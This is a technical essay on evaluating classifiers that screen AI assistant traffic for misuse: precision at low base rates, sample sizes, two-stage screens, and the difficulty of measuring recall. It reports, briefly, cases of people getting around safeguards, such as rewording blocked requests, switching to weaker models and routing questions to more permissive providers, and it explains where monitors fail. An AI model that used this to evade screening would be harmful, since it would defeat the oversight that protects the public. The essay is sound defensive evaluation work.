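A developer who reads that a retrained guard catches far more disguised requests should first check that the old and new versions had the same false positive rate on the same real traffic, and that neither was trained on that traffic. If each guard is compared at its default threshold, the new one can seem better at detection only because its threshold is looser. Plotting both guards over a range of thresholds, as Karne did, also helps because the comparison can change between a 1% and a 2% false positive rate.

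Test requests must not repeat training requests, even in different words, because a reworded copy tests the guard's memory. Unseen benchmarks need the same check for overlap with training data. Karne removed 313 of WildJailbreak's 2,000 harmful prompts because they matched or nearly matched something in the training text.

The harmless set needs requests in the style of the new training examples. Without them, the version with 98% recall looks like the best guard. The set should also include requests from the people whose harmless requests are likely to be flagged. Karne's harmless tests include none from security defenders, and the rise in XSTest flags after every kind of retraining in the table gives reason to expect that the new guards would stop more of their requests. Running the competition prompts through the guard before and after retraining would test this directly.

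## Setting the threshold when misuse is rare

Karne set every guard's threshold to flag 1% of harmless chat, which makes the guards comparable. On a live service, flagging 1% of harmless requests would produce mostly false alarms, because harmless requests vastly outnumber misuse. A developer choosing a threshold for deployment needs to know what share of flagged requests will be misuse. That share depends heavily on the base rate of misuse in the service's traffic.

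### Precision by Bayes' rule

Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Flagged misuse makes up a share πr of all requests, and flagged harmless requests make up a share (1 − π)f, so

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a misuse request gets flagged into the chance that a flagged request is misuse.

Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, 100 of them misuse, and its request classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 misuse requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%, so a reviewer would have to read, on average, about 112 flagged requests to find one case of misuse.

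For 50% precision, false flags would have to fall from 9,999 to 90. That is a false positive rate of 90 / 999,900, or about 0.009%, which is one false alarm in roughly 11,000 harmless requests. The next table gives precision for other combinations, with recall fixed at 90%.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
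| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The diagonals match because, when misuse is rare, a tenfold drop in the base rate has the same effect on precision as a tenfold rise in the false positive rate. A developer who knows only that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 requests are misuse therefore cannot tell whether a false positive rate of 0.1% will give a precision of 47% or 0.9%. She has to estimate the base rate from her own traffic.

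Bayes' rule is often easier to use in odds:

odds that a flagged request is misuse = π / (1 − π) × r / f.

In the example, the odds that a request is misuse are 1 to 9,999 before any flag. A flag multiplies them by r / f, which is 90, giving odds of about 1 to 111. The developer can measure r / f on test sets. Of two classifiers, the one with the higher ratio has the higher precision at any base rate.

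*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to programs that check whether the references in a scientific paper are real. It assumes that 2% of citations are fabricated, which is probably far higher than the rate of misuse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 5.0% of real references, a ratio of 9.5, so about 16% of its flags would be right. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% but wrongly flagged 70.2%, so under 3% of its flags would be right. A simple lookup of each reference's identifier had the lowest false positive rate of the independent checkers, 4.3%, but it caught only 21.8% of the fabrications, so its precision would be about 9%.

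### The argument in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem with intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, whose computers log a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records contained traces of an intrusion, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

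A system that caught every intrusion would still need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% would reduce the share of real alarms only to 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent, about 2% of alarms would be real. The base-rate fallacy is people's habit of ignoring the base rate when they judge such probabilities. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, but nearly everyone guesses far higher.

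Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited by "its ability to suppress false alarms" (quoted in Beznosov, 2012, *Intrusion Detection*). He also advised judging the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. The same advice would help developers of misuse screens, because when misuse is rare, a classifier that passes 99% of harmless requests can still raise 111 false flags for each true one.

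Axelsson assumed figures for an imaginary installation because real figures were hard to get, and he called his assumptions reasonable. A developer of an AI assistant has real traffic and can measure the figures instead, although measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires reading many requests.

### What recall changes

Most flagged requests are false flags, so a change in recall has little visible effect on the flagged pile. For example, Karne's retraining raised Qwen3Guard's recall on answered indirect requests from 24% to 89% at the same false positive rate. If all 100 misuse requests in the example were of that kind, the two versions would compare as follows.

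| | Recall 24% | Recall 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse flagged | 24 | 89 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total flags | 10,023 | 10,088 |
| Precision | 0.24% | 0.88% |
| Misuse that passes | 76 | 11 |

Reviewers would see almost the same number of flags from either guard, and over 99% of them would be harmless. But the guard with lower recall lets through about seven times as much misuse. A team that tracks only the number of flags and the share that are actual misuse could easily miss a large drop in recall, because reviewers never see the requests a guard lets through.

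Recall also falls as the threshold rises, so the 90% recall in the first table is optimistic for the right-hand columns. When Karne tightened the thresholds from flagging 1% of harmless chat to flagging 0.1%, two of the seven classifiers caught none of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Reaching 50% precision requires flagging only 0.009%, which is about ten times stricter again. At that threshold, a single classifier may lose most of its recall on disguised requests.

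### How many harmless requests the test needs

The developer measures the false positive rate by running the classifier on a sample of harmless requests. If the true rate is f and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no flags in n requests is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small f, (1 − f)ⁿ is close to e^(−nf), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is

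f ≤ about 3 / n.

If the classifier flags none of 1,000 harmless requests, the developer can therefore conclude only that its false positive rate is probably below 0.3%. At 0.3%, the million-request example would have about 3,000 false flags. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.01%, the developer needs about 30,000 harmless requests without a flag, and for 0.009% about 33,000.

If the classifier flags any of the sample, the developer can estimate the flag rate instead of only bounding it, but an estimate based on few flags is rough. Karne's pool has 10,000 prompts. A threshold that flags 1% of them is based on 100 prompts, and the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. A threshold that flags 0.1% is based on ten prompts, and the range is about 0.05% to 0.18%. The pool is too small to set a threshold that flags 0.01%, because the threshold would depend on a single prompt.

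Evidence about false positives can be much weaker for unusual inputs, as in Google's tests of its Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues had 33,132 short harmless prompts but only 812 very long ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. One probe flagged none of the 812, but by the 3/n bound its true false positive rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.37%. The result is also less impressive because the same probe missed 88% of the attacks placed in long prompts.

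The bound also assumes that the sample resembles the traffic to be screened, and public conversations often don't. Karne's thresholds gave higher flag rates on a second chat collection, and at those rates the example would have 20,000 to 36,000 false flags instead of 9,999. Flag rates can also be lower on real traffic than on the sample. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two of Anthropic's classifier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but the systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

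Even a sample of the developer's own traffic needs to come from many different people. Thirty thousand messages from 300 accounts are much weaker evidence than 30,000 messages from 30,000 accounts, because one person's messages tend to be similar, so a classifier that passes one will probably pass most of the others.

### When the harmless sample contains misuse

A sample drawn from live traffic is mostly harmless but not entirely. If a share π of it is misuse, then the flag rate the developer measures is

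measured rate = (1 − π)f + πr.

At a loose threshold, the second term, πr, hardly affects the measured rate. With π at 1 in 10,000, recall (r) at 90% and f at 1%, the measured rate is 1.009%. At the strict threshold in the example, f and πr are both 0.009%, so the measured rate is double the true one.

A developer who assumes every flag in the sample is a false alarm will raise the threshold to remove them all. The misuse requests in the sample are likely to have some of the highest scores, so she would raise it until the classifier missed them. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 requests has about a 95% chance of containing at least one misuse request, so a sample large enough to support a false alarm rate of 0.01% will probably contain misuse.

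People can fix this by reading the flagged requests in the sample and removing the real misuse before calculating the rate. At strict thresholds, this means reading a handful of requests. The unflagged misuse can stay because it barely changes the denominator.

Cleaning the sample with another classifier is less work but introduces the opposite error, a measured false positive rate that is too low. A filter for toxic conversations, like the one Karne used, also removes some harmless requests, disproportionately the alarming-looking ones that a guard would flag by mistake. Filtering with the classifier under test would be worse, since it would remove every request the classifier flagged and the measured rate would be zero.

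### Adding a second stage

Few classifiers can reach a false positive rate of 0.009% with useful recall on their own, so developers often use two. The first uses little compute and screens every request, while a more accurate one that uses more compute checks only the requests the first one flags. Developers can set a loose threshold for the first classifier because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

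In the example, the first stage flags 90 misuse requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose the second stage keeps 95% of the misuse requests and 1% of the harmless ones. About 86 misuse requests and 100 harmless ones remain, and precision rises from 0.9% to 46%. If the second stage instead keeps 10% of the harmless requests, about 1,000 of them remain and precision is 8%.

The difference between 46% and 8% comes entirely from how often the second classifier flags harmless requests that the first has already flagged. It may flag only 1% of ordinary traffic but a larger share of these requests, which may include a penetration tester's questions or a novelist's poisoning scene. If both classifiers learned from similar data, they will tend to make the same mistakes. The developer therefore has to measure the second stage on the first stage's false flags. In a harmless sample of 30,000, the first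 stage would produce about 300 false flags. If the second stage kept none of them, the 3/n bound would support a rate of at most 1%.

Errors on misuse requests have a different effect. A two-stage screen flags a request only if both classifiers flag it, so it misses every request the first stage misses. Second-stage misses on those same requests don't add to the total. Shared misses are harmful when a developer flags whatever either classifier flags, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. Most of the pairs Karne tested shared misses.

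Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that activation probes are useful in combination with text classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break Anthropic's safeguards, the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less closely correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. A weighted average of the probe and the text classifier stopped more attacks than either alone. They chose each pair's weights on the test exchanges, which inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well. All of the exchanges were attempts to get harmful help, so the test shows that the two classifiers miss different attacks, but not whether they raise false alarms on different harmless requests. The choice between 46% and 8% depends on those false alarms, which have to be measured on harmless data.

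According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of OpenAI's screening for biological misuse is a fast classifier that decides only whether a message is about biology. This keeps recall high with little computation, but it sends students' homework and laboratory questions to the second stage along with the dangerous requests. The second stage therefore needs a low false positive rate on ordinary biology in particular.

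Google's version uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes requests below the lower threshold, immediately flags those above the upper one, and has a language model judge those in between. Skipping the language model for low and high scores saves money, but nothing checks the probe's most confident false alarms. Anthropic's system sends every exchange above its probe's threshold to a text classifier and combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight.

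### Error rates that developers have published

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues ran the newest version as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live traffic throughout December 2025. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

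Out of every million requests, the first stage escalated 55,000 and the second stage flagged 500, fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. The 0.05% flag rate counts any genuine misuse along with the false alarms, so the false positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%.

The precision of those flags is unknown. If misuse were as common as in the example, at most 100 of the 500 flags could be correct, so precision could not exceed 20%. Requests for help with these weapons are a narrow category of misuse, so they are probably rarer than misuse is in the example.

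Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first published version of the system. That comparison covers several changes at once, and the paper's own table shows a smaller recent improvement. The preceding generation flagged 0.073% of production traffic, and an intermediate two-stage version flagged 0.036%, less than the final one. The final version cost about one-eighth as much to run as the intermediate one and was more resistant to attack. People trying to break it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours.

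Google's figures are closer to error rates in the textbook sense, because Kramár and colleagues measured them on labelled test sets. The table shows their selected probe's results beside Anthropic's.

| Figure | Value | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: traffic flagged | 0.05% | Live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, genuine misuse included |
| Anthropic: traffic sent to second stage | about 5.5% | The same traffic |
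| Google: false positives | 0.7% | 33,132 short, harmless coding prompts |
| Google: false positives | 1.2% | 812 harmless coding prompts of extreme length |
| Google: false positives | 6.7% | Short, harmless security questions that resemble attacks |
| Google: false positives | 11.5% | Harmless security conversations over several turns |
| Google: attacks missed | 8.6% | 918 short attack requests that security experts labelled |
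| Google: attacks missed | 42.5% | 431 attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro hid inside a narrative |

Two of these sets are small. The percentages that Kramár and colleagues report for the multi-turn conversations are all consistent with a set of 61. If the set is that size, 11.5% is seven conversations, and the true rate could be between about 5% and 22%.

If 1 in 10,000 requests is misuse, the Google probe's 0.7% false positive rate and 91.4% recall on short attacks give a precision of 1.3% by Bayes' rule. The comparison with Anthropic's 0.05% is unfair to the probe because it is one stage of a system and covers the hard case of cyberattacks. The probe's rates come from tests that informed the version Google deployed, and a live system may use a different threshold.

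System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, may also give a monitor's recall. That figure is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold and a description of the harmful requests used to measure it. A monitor with 90% recall on requests that state their aim openly could still have recall as low as the 4% that Llama Guard 3 had on the indirect requests Gemma answered. The reader also needs to know whether the figure is for the first stage, the second or the whole chain, since a chain of two independent stages, each with 90% recall, catches 81%.

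### From requests to accounts

Developers act on accounts as well as on single requests, and false flags accumulate over an account's life. A person who sends 1,000 harmless messages to a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

of being flagged at least once. If one flag marks an account as suspicious, most heavy users will eventually be suspects.

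Requiring several flags per account greatly improves precision if the errors are independent. Suppose the example's million requests come from 1,000 accounts with 1,000 messages each, and ten of the accounts sent ten misuse requests each. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 626 of the 990 harmless accounts have at least one flag, so a one-flag rule has an account-level precision of 1.6%. A five-flag rule still catches practically all ten misusers, but only about four harmless accounts reach five flags by chance, which raises precision to 73%.

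That result depends mostly on the independence assumption. Suppose instead that all the false flags fall on a tenth of the harmless accounts, say those of 99 people who defend computer networks, whose messages are falsely flagged 1% of the time. The average rate is still 0.1%, but each of these people would get ten false flags on average. About 96 of them would reach five, and the precision of the five-flag rule would drop to 9%. The rule would still produce fewer suspects than the one-flag rule, but nearly all of them would be doing legitimate work that uses alarming language. There is reason to expect this pattern, because assistants refused defenders' requests at very uneven rates in Campbell and colleagues' competition data. A developer can check for it by counting false flags per account in a sample instead of averaging over messages.

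The five-flag rule also depends more on recall than the single-request screen does. If recall were 24% instead of 90%, only about a quarter of the ten misusers would reach five flags, even counting false flags on their harmless messages. Counting flags also won't catch a person who sends one dangerous request and leaves.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma for computer networks. Hackers are such a small share of users that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes a family of waiting-time policies, which specify when to respond to signals instead of responding to each one immediately. Waiting suits misuse that needs many requests, such as running a long series of cyberattacks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 similarly describes the company's cyber safeguards as aimed at making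 malicious use at scale harder while leaving everyday security work possible. Waiting works much less well for a single request for a weapon recipe, because the first answer may do all the damage.

### What a wrong flag costs

The right precision depends on what happens to a flagged request. Let B be the harm that acting on a misuse request prevents, and C the harm that acting on a harmless one causes. If p is precision, flagging does more good than harm when pB > (1 − p)C, or

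B / C > (1 − p) / p.

At the example's precision of 0.9%, the harm prevented by a correct flag has to be at least 111 times the harm done by a wrong one. At 46%, it has to be only about 1.2 times as large. Both precisions are averages over all flags, and a screen can do more good than harm on average while its lowest-scoring flags do more harm than good. To set the threshold, the developer should therefore apply the same test to the requests that score just above it, which are the least likely of the flagged requests to be misuse.

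A harmless user whose request is blocked loses one answer, and she can often ask again in other words. A B / C of 111 is easy to defend for help with a weapon of mass destruction, but much harder to defend for a phishing email. B should count only the requests that the assistant would have answered.

Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by giving a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false positive rate on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, the tenfold weight on ordinary false alarms favours harmless users less than it seems to when misuse is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, there are 9,999 harmless requests for each misuse request, so the weights imply that one missed attack is about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If misuse were 1 in 1,000, they would imply that a missed attack is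 about as bad as 100 false alarms. Using the same weights for another service therefore involves an assumption about how rare misuse is there.

Human review spares harmless users most of the inconvenience, but it takes staff time and reduces users' privacy somewhat, since someone reads their messages. Bin Safi's volunteers needed about 75 minutes to label 100 responses. At that speed, for every million requests, reviewing the first stage's 10,089 flags would take about 126 hours, and reviewing the 186 that remain after the better second stage would take a little over two. Both estimates are probably low, because judging misuse is harder than judging whether a response complied.

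Reviewers also stop taking alarms seriously when most are false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies in power stations, mills and ships suggested that operators would already have stopped trusting a system if half its alarms were false. A review team that finds one real case in 112 flags could miss that case because it is used to dismissing flags. Mixing known misuse requests into the queue would show how often reviewers miss them.

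Of the three actions, banning an account does the most harm to a harmless person, who may lose her work and her access and usually has little chance to argue. It therefore needs the highest precision, and the errors in an account rule are the hardest to see in averages. Even under the favourable version of the five-flag rule, with 73% precision, more than a quarter of the bans would fall on people who had asked for nothing harmful. Under the version with clustered errors, over nine-tenths would. Kim and colleagues recommend that a citation checker's flag, which accuses a named author, should only prompt a person to look. A flag on an account calls for the same caution, and the reviewer can read the whole conversation, and any others on the account, before deciding.

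## Estimating what the screen misses in live traffic

Once a screen is running, people review the requests it flags and decide which are misuse. Their decisions give the developer a good measure of precision but not of recall, because nobody reads the requests that the classifier passed. Recall computed from the reviewed requests would be 100% for any classifier, since the classifier flagged all of them.

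### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when doctors check the diagnosis mainly in people who screened positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Imaging is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5.

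Among biopsied patients, imaging found 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 patients with normal images had biopsies, so the 5 cases found among them represent about 50. Of the 100 patients with abnormal images, 75 had biopsies, so the 50 cases found among them represent about 67. The corrected recall is 67 / 117, or 57%.

The correction depends heavily on how many missed cases the biopsies happen to find. With one missed case instead of five, the corrected recall would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also cite a cervical cancer study that found no missed cases and reported a corrected recall of 100%. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

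This difficulty is worse in misuse screening. In the million-request example, the classifier catches 90 of 100 misuse requests, so its true recall is 90%, and the ten it misses are among 989,911 unflagged requests. A random review of 1,000 unflagged requests has about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. If the review finds none, as will almost always happen, the corrected recall is 100%. If it finds one, that request represents about 990, and the corrected recall drops to 8%.

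If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged requests and find no misuse, the 3/n rule implies only that misuse is probably below 0.3% of unflagged traffic. The screen could still have missed up to 2,970 misuse requests, so its recall could be as low as 3%. To rule out recall below 50%, reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged requests and find no misuse.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, the sample size n must satisfy

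(1 − n / 989,911)¹⁰ = 0.05,

which gives about 256,000 requests. At the speed of Bin Safi's volunteers, that would take 3,200 hours. On average the reviewers would find two or three misses, and the recall estimate would be 96% if they found one and 89% if they found three. Waiting for more traffic doesn't help much. With ten times as many requests and ten times as many misses, the required sample would be about 292,000.

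Medical studies can often check a large share of the people who screen negative. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* followed up 92 of the 205 participants whom a screening test had rated low-risk. Checking the same share of the unflagged requests would mean reviewing about 444,000, most of them private messages from people who had done nothing wrong.

### Looking where misses are likelier

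Reviewers find more misses per hour if they read the unflagged requests with the highest scores. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer also samples the rest at random and weights each miss by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose six of the ten misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests and four are among the other 980,000. Reviewers read all of the first group and a random 10,000 of the second. They find the six but have only a 4% chance of finding any of the other four, so they will usually estimate recall at 94%. If they find one of the four, it counts as 98 misses and the estimate drops to 46%.

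Misses with low scores seem common. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained small probes to detect the unsafe items that a guard model had passed. Some probes used only the guard's score, and others used its internal activations. The table gives the share of missed items that each kind of probe recovered on two public datasets.

| Guard | Score only (PKU-SafeRLHF / WildGuardMix) | Internal activations (same datasets) |
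|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% / 10% | 70% / 35% |
| WildGuard | 6% / 3% | 38% / 29% |
| Beaver | 70% / 45% | 81% / 55% |

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard usually scored the unsafe content they missed well below the threshold, so reading the requests just under it would reveal few of their misses. Beaver's score was a much better guide to its misses. A developer who runs her own guard can instead rank unflagged requests with a probe on the guard's activations, though the probe may miss kinds of misuse that are absent from its labelled training examples.

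A developer can avoid searching for misuse by sending known misuse requests through the live system and counting how many it flags. With 200 of them, she can estimate a recall of 90% to within about four points, and she will notice quickly if a software change breaks the screen. But the estimate applies only to the kinds of request she planted. If she measures 90% on plainly worded requests, but half of the real misuse is indirect and the screen catches only 24% of that, as the untouched Qwen3Guard did in Karne's tests, real recall is 57%. Planting single requests also cannot measure how well the screen catches misuse spread across many ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian buyer who used Claude to get around European export controls through quote requests and supplier searches that each looked mundane.

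A second detector can also help estimate the first classifier's recall. People check the second detector's flags, and the estimate is the share of confirmed misuse requests that the first classifier also flagged. If the second detector finds 60 misuse requests and the first classifier had flagged 54 of them, the estimate is 90%. This assumes that the second detector is as likely to find a request the first missed as one it caught. If both are weak on the same disguises, the estimate will be too high. For example, if the first classifier caught 90 of 100 misuse requests, the second might find 58 of those 90 but only 2 of the 10 missed ones, and the estimate would be 97% instead of 90%. Most pairs of classifiers in Karne's tests shared misses, so this method is likely to overestimate recall.

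Still, using a capable language model may be the way to find misses with the least human work. If the model read all the unflagged traffic and wrongly flagged 0.1% of it, people would spend 12 hours checking about 990 requests. If it also recognised half of the misses, they would find about five. Those five would be useful for retraining but couldn't settle the recall figure. Using people to label the flagged requests and a model to label the rest also introduces a bias, which medical researchers call differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a lung-scan study in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard follow-up X-ray. For the other 74, researchers took the lack of later evidence of a clot to mean there was none. A weaker check on the negatives tends to find fewer misses, which makes recall look better.

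Developers learn of some misuse from sources other than the screen. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside the company's own detection tools. When an outside source identifies a misuser, the developer can search that person's past messages and count how many the classifier flagged. This avoids verification bias because the classifier didn't select the case. However, such cases are few and overrepresent misuse that outsiders could see. The messages may also no longer exist. One platform in Anthropic's report, which served virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service, sent its traffic through an arrangement under which the provider keeps no data.

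Reviewers can also find misses by reading the other messages from an account with a confirmed flag. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that developed rocket guidance software and spread the work over many sessions to hide its purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Reading the other messages from the accounts that sent the blocked requests would find some of the missed ones, but it would not find misuse by people the classifier never flagged.

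### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

A developer may hope to skip the reading and work out the amount of misuse from the share of traffic that the classifier flags. That share is itself a bad estimate of the base rate, as Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed for diseases. Their correction subtracts the expected false alarms and adjusts for recall. If q is the flag rate, f the false positive rate and r the recall, the estimated base rate is

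π = (q − f) / (r − f).

Suppose the classifier flags 1.05% of traffic and has a recall of 90%. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate | Misuse requests per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.28% | 2,800 |
| 0.9% | 0.17% | 1,700 |
| 1.0% | 0.056% | 560 |
| 1.1% | −0.056% | impossible |

All four false positive rates are within the margin of error of a test like Karne's, which used 10,000 harmless requests. According to the documentation for *correct_sero_misclass*, software for correcting blood-test surveys, the estimator can give values outside 0 to 1. Rounding a negative value up to zero would mean reporting no misuse when the calculation had failed.

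Errors in recall have a milder effect. If recall were 45% instead of 90%, the estimate of 0.056% would roughly double.

The estimate is useless when the uncertainty in the false positive rate is as large as the gap between the flag rate and the false positive rate. In the million-request example, the flag rate is 1.0089% and the gap is 0.0089 percentage points. Measuring the false positive rate to within that margin would take about 4.8 million requests known to be harmless. Nobody can certify that many, because a live sample of that size would contain about 480 misuse requests. The estimate is also useless if the false positive rate comes from unrepresentative traffic, however large the sample.

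Reviewed flags give a better starting point. If reviewers confirm 90 misuse requests per million, the base rate is at least 90 per million, regardless of the false alarm rate. Dividing 90 by the classifier's recall gives the full base rate, which is 100 per million if recall is 90% and 375 per million if it is 24%. The developer therefore still needs to know the recall, which her operational data can't provide.

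### When the traffic changes

Any estimate of recall goes out of date. A new version of the assistant changes recall on answered requests even if the classifier stays the same. An activation probe may also stop working, because the new version's activations differ from those the probe was trained on.

People can also switch models. Anthropic found a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used only two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Recall measured on the flagship model would not have applied to that traffic.

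New users change the false positive rate. Suppose the rate is 1% until security companies join. They send one request in fifty, and the classifier wrongly flags 6% of their requests, so the overall rate rises to 1.1%. A developer who still assumes 1% would calculate from the Rogan–Gladen formula that there are about 1,100 misuse requests per million, even though the extra flags all came from legitimate customers.

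Users who reword after being blocked cause the opposite error. Each successful rewording turns a flag into a miss, so the number of flags can fall while misuse stays the same or grows. After Anthropic shut down the virologists' platform, its operator returned within days. He then modified the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, with an automated test that failed if a question Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. To Anthropic, this would have looked like less misuse. The research continued, and Claude helped edit write-ups that emphasised how the altered virus lost functions instead of gaining them.

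### Regime-conditional verification

Sandoval and Topcu's method is meant to correct a deployed classifier and warn when traffic changes, without new labels. They treat the classifier's two verdicts as separate regimes, each with its own probe, because a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing something unsafe and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless. Each probe uses the classifier's activations to estimate the probability that the verdict breaks the deployer's written policy. If that probability exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict.

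They tested this on Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver with the two datasets in the table above, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano as the reference for what the policy required. Agreement with its labels rose in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, and the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had missed. The share of harmless items blocked rose in three combinations, by up to 7 points, and fell in the other three. Separate probes beat a single shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons.

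Closer agreement with the judge can make a classifier less accurate. Measured against human labels, WildGuard's accuracy on WildGuardMix fell from 98.7% to 95.7% after correction, because the method had pulled its verdicts towards GPT-5-Nano's. WildGuard had been trained on part of that dataset, which left little room for improvement.

The system detects change by counting the verdicts that the probes flag as doubtful and raising an alarm when the count stays above its normal level. Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten attack campaigns against Llama Guard 3, each using a harm category that the probes had not been trained on. They ran each campaign ten times, with its share of traffic rising steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median campaign share of 11.5%, but it also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs with no campaign. A simpler monitor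 that tracked only the distribution of the classifier's scores also detected the campaign in all 100 runs, slightly later, at 13.4%, and had no false alarms.

After each alarm, the system requested 300 new labels and refitted the probes, up to four times. It accepted a repair if recall and false alarms stayed within five points of their earlier levels on 300 further items. This succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes and used a median of 600 labels. Recall improved in only 44 of those 79, and the median gain was 1.4 points. The other 21 episodes called for retraining the classifier itself, which the study tried in only one of them. When the size of the dataset was the only limit on labels, 87 of the 100 repairs succeeded.

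The main problem for misuse screening is scale, because an 11.5% share is more than 1,000 times the base rate in the million-request example. If misuse there rose tenfold, it would still be only 0.1% of traffic, and nothing in these tests suggests that the monitor would detect the increase. Such a monitor can reveal a large influx of a new kind of request, but not a few people asking for nerve agents. The simulated campaigns were also limited to single exchanges in English.

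A further test ran attack campaigns one after another, adding each to the system's baseline of normal traffic after the system had made a repair. In two of the five sequences, the last campaign raised no alarm. By then, earlier attacks made up more than two-fifths of the "normal" traffic. The system requests labels only after an alarm, so when there is none, nobody learns what it missed. A developer who relies on such a monitor therefore still needs scheduled reviews, whether or not it raises an alarm.

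### What developers' misuse counts measure

Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks and fraud to biology. The cases show that some kinds of misuse happen, and in some cases how people got past the safeguards. They cannot show how common each kind is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse".

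The largest count comes from a separate study in which Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found, and that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The true number of such accounts would be about 920 if they had found 90% of them, about 3,500 if they had found 24%, and about 21,000 if they had found 4%. The banned accounts are also a poor sample of misusers. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the most common activity was building offensive tools such as malware, in 67.3% of the accounts. That may be because attackers mostly do this, or because malware is easier to detect than an innocent-looking question about a company's network.

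Trends in such counts are just as ambiguous. Anthropic has updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors, so a rise in bans next year could come from more misuse or better detection.

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that people had asked ChatGPT for help with biological weapons and poisons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that hundreds of users had done so since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, US law does not generally require a report, and OpenAI told the Journal that it contacts police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk.

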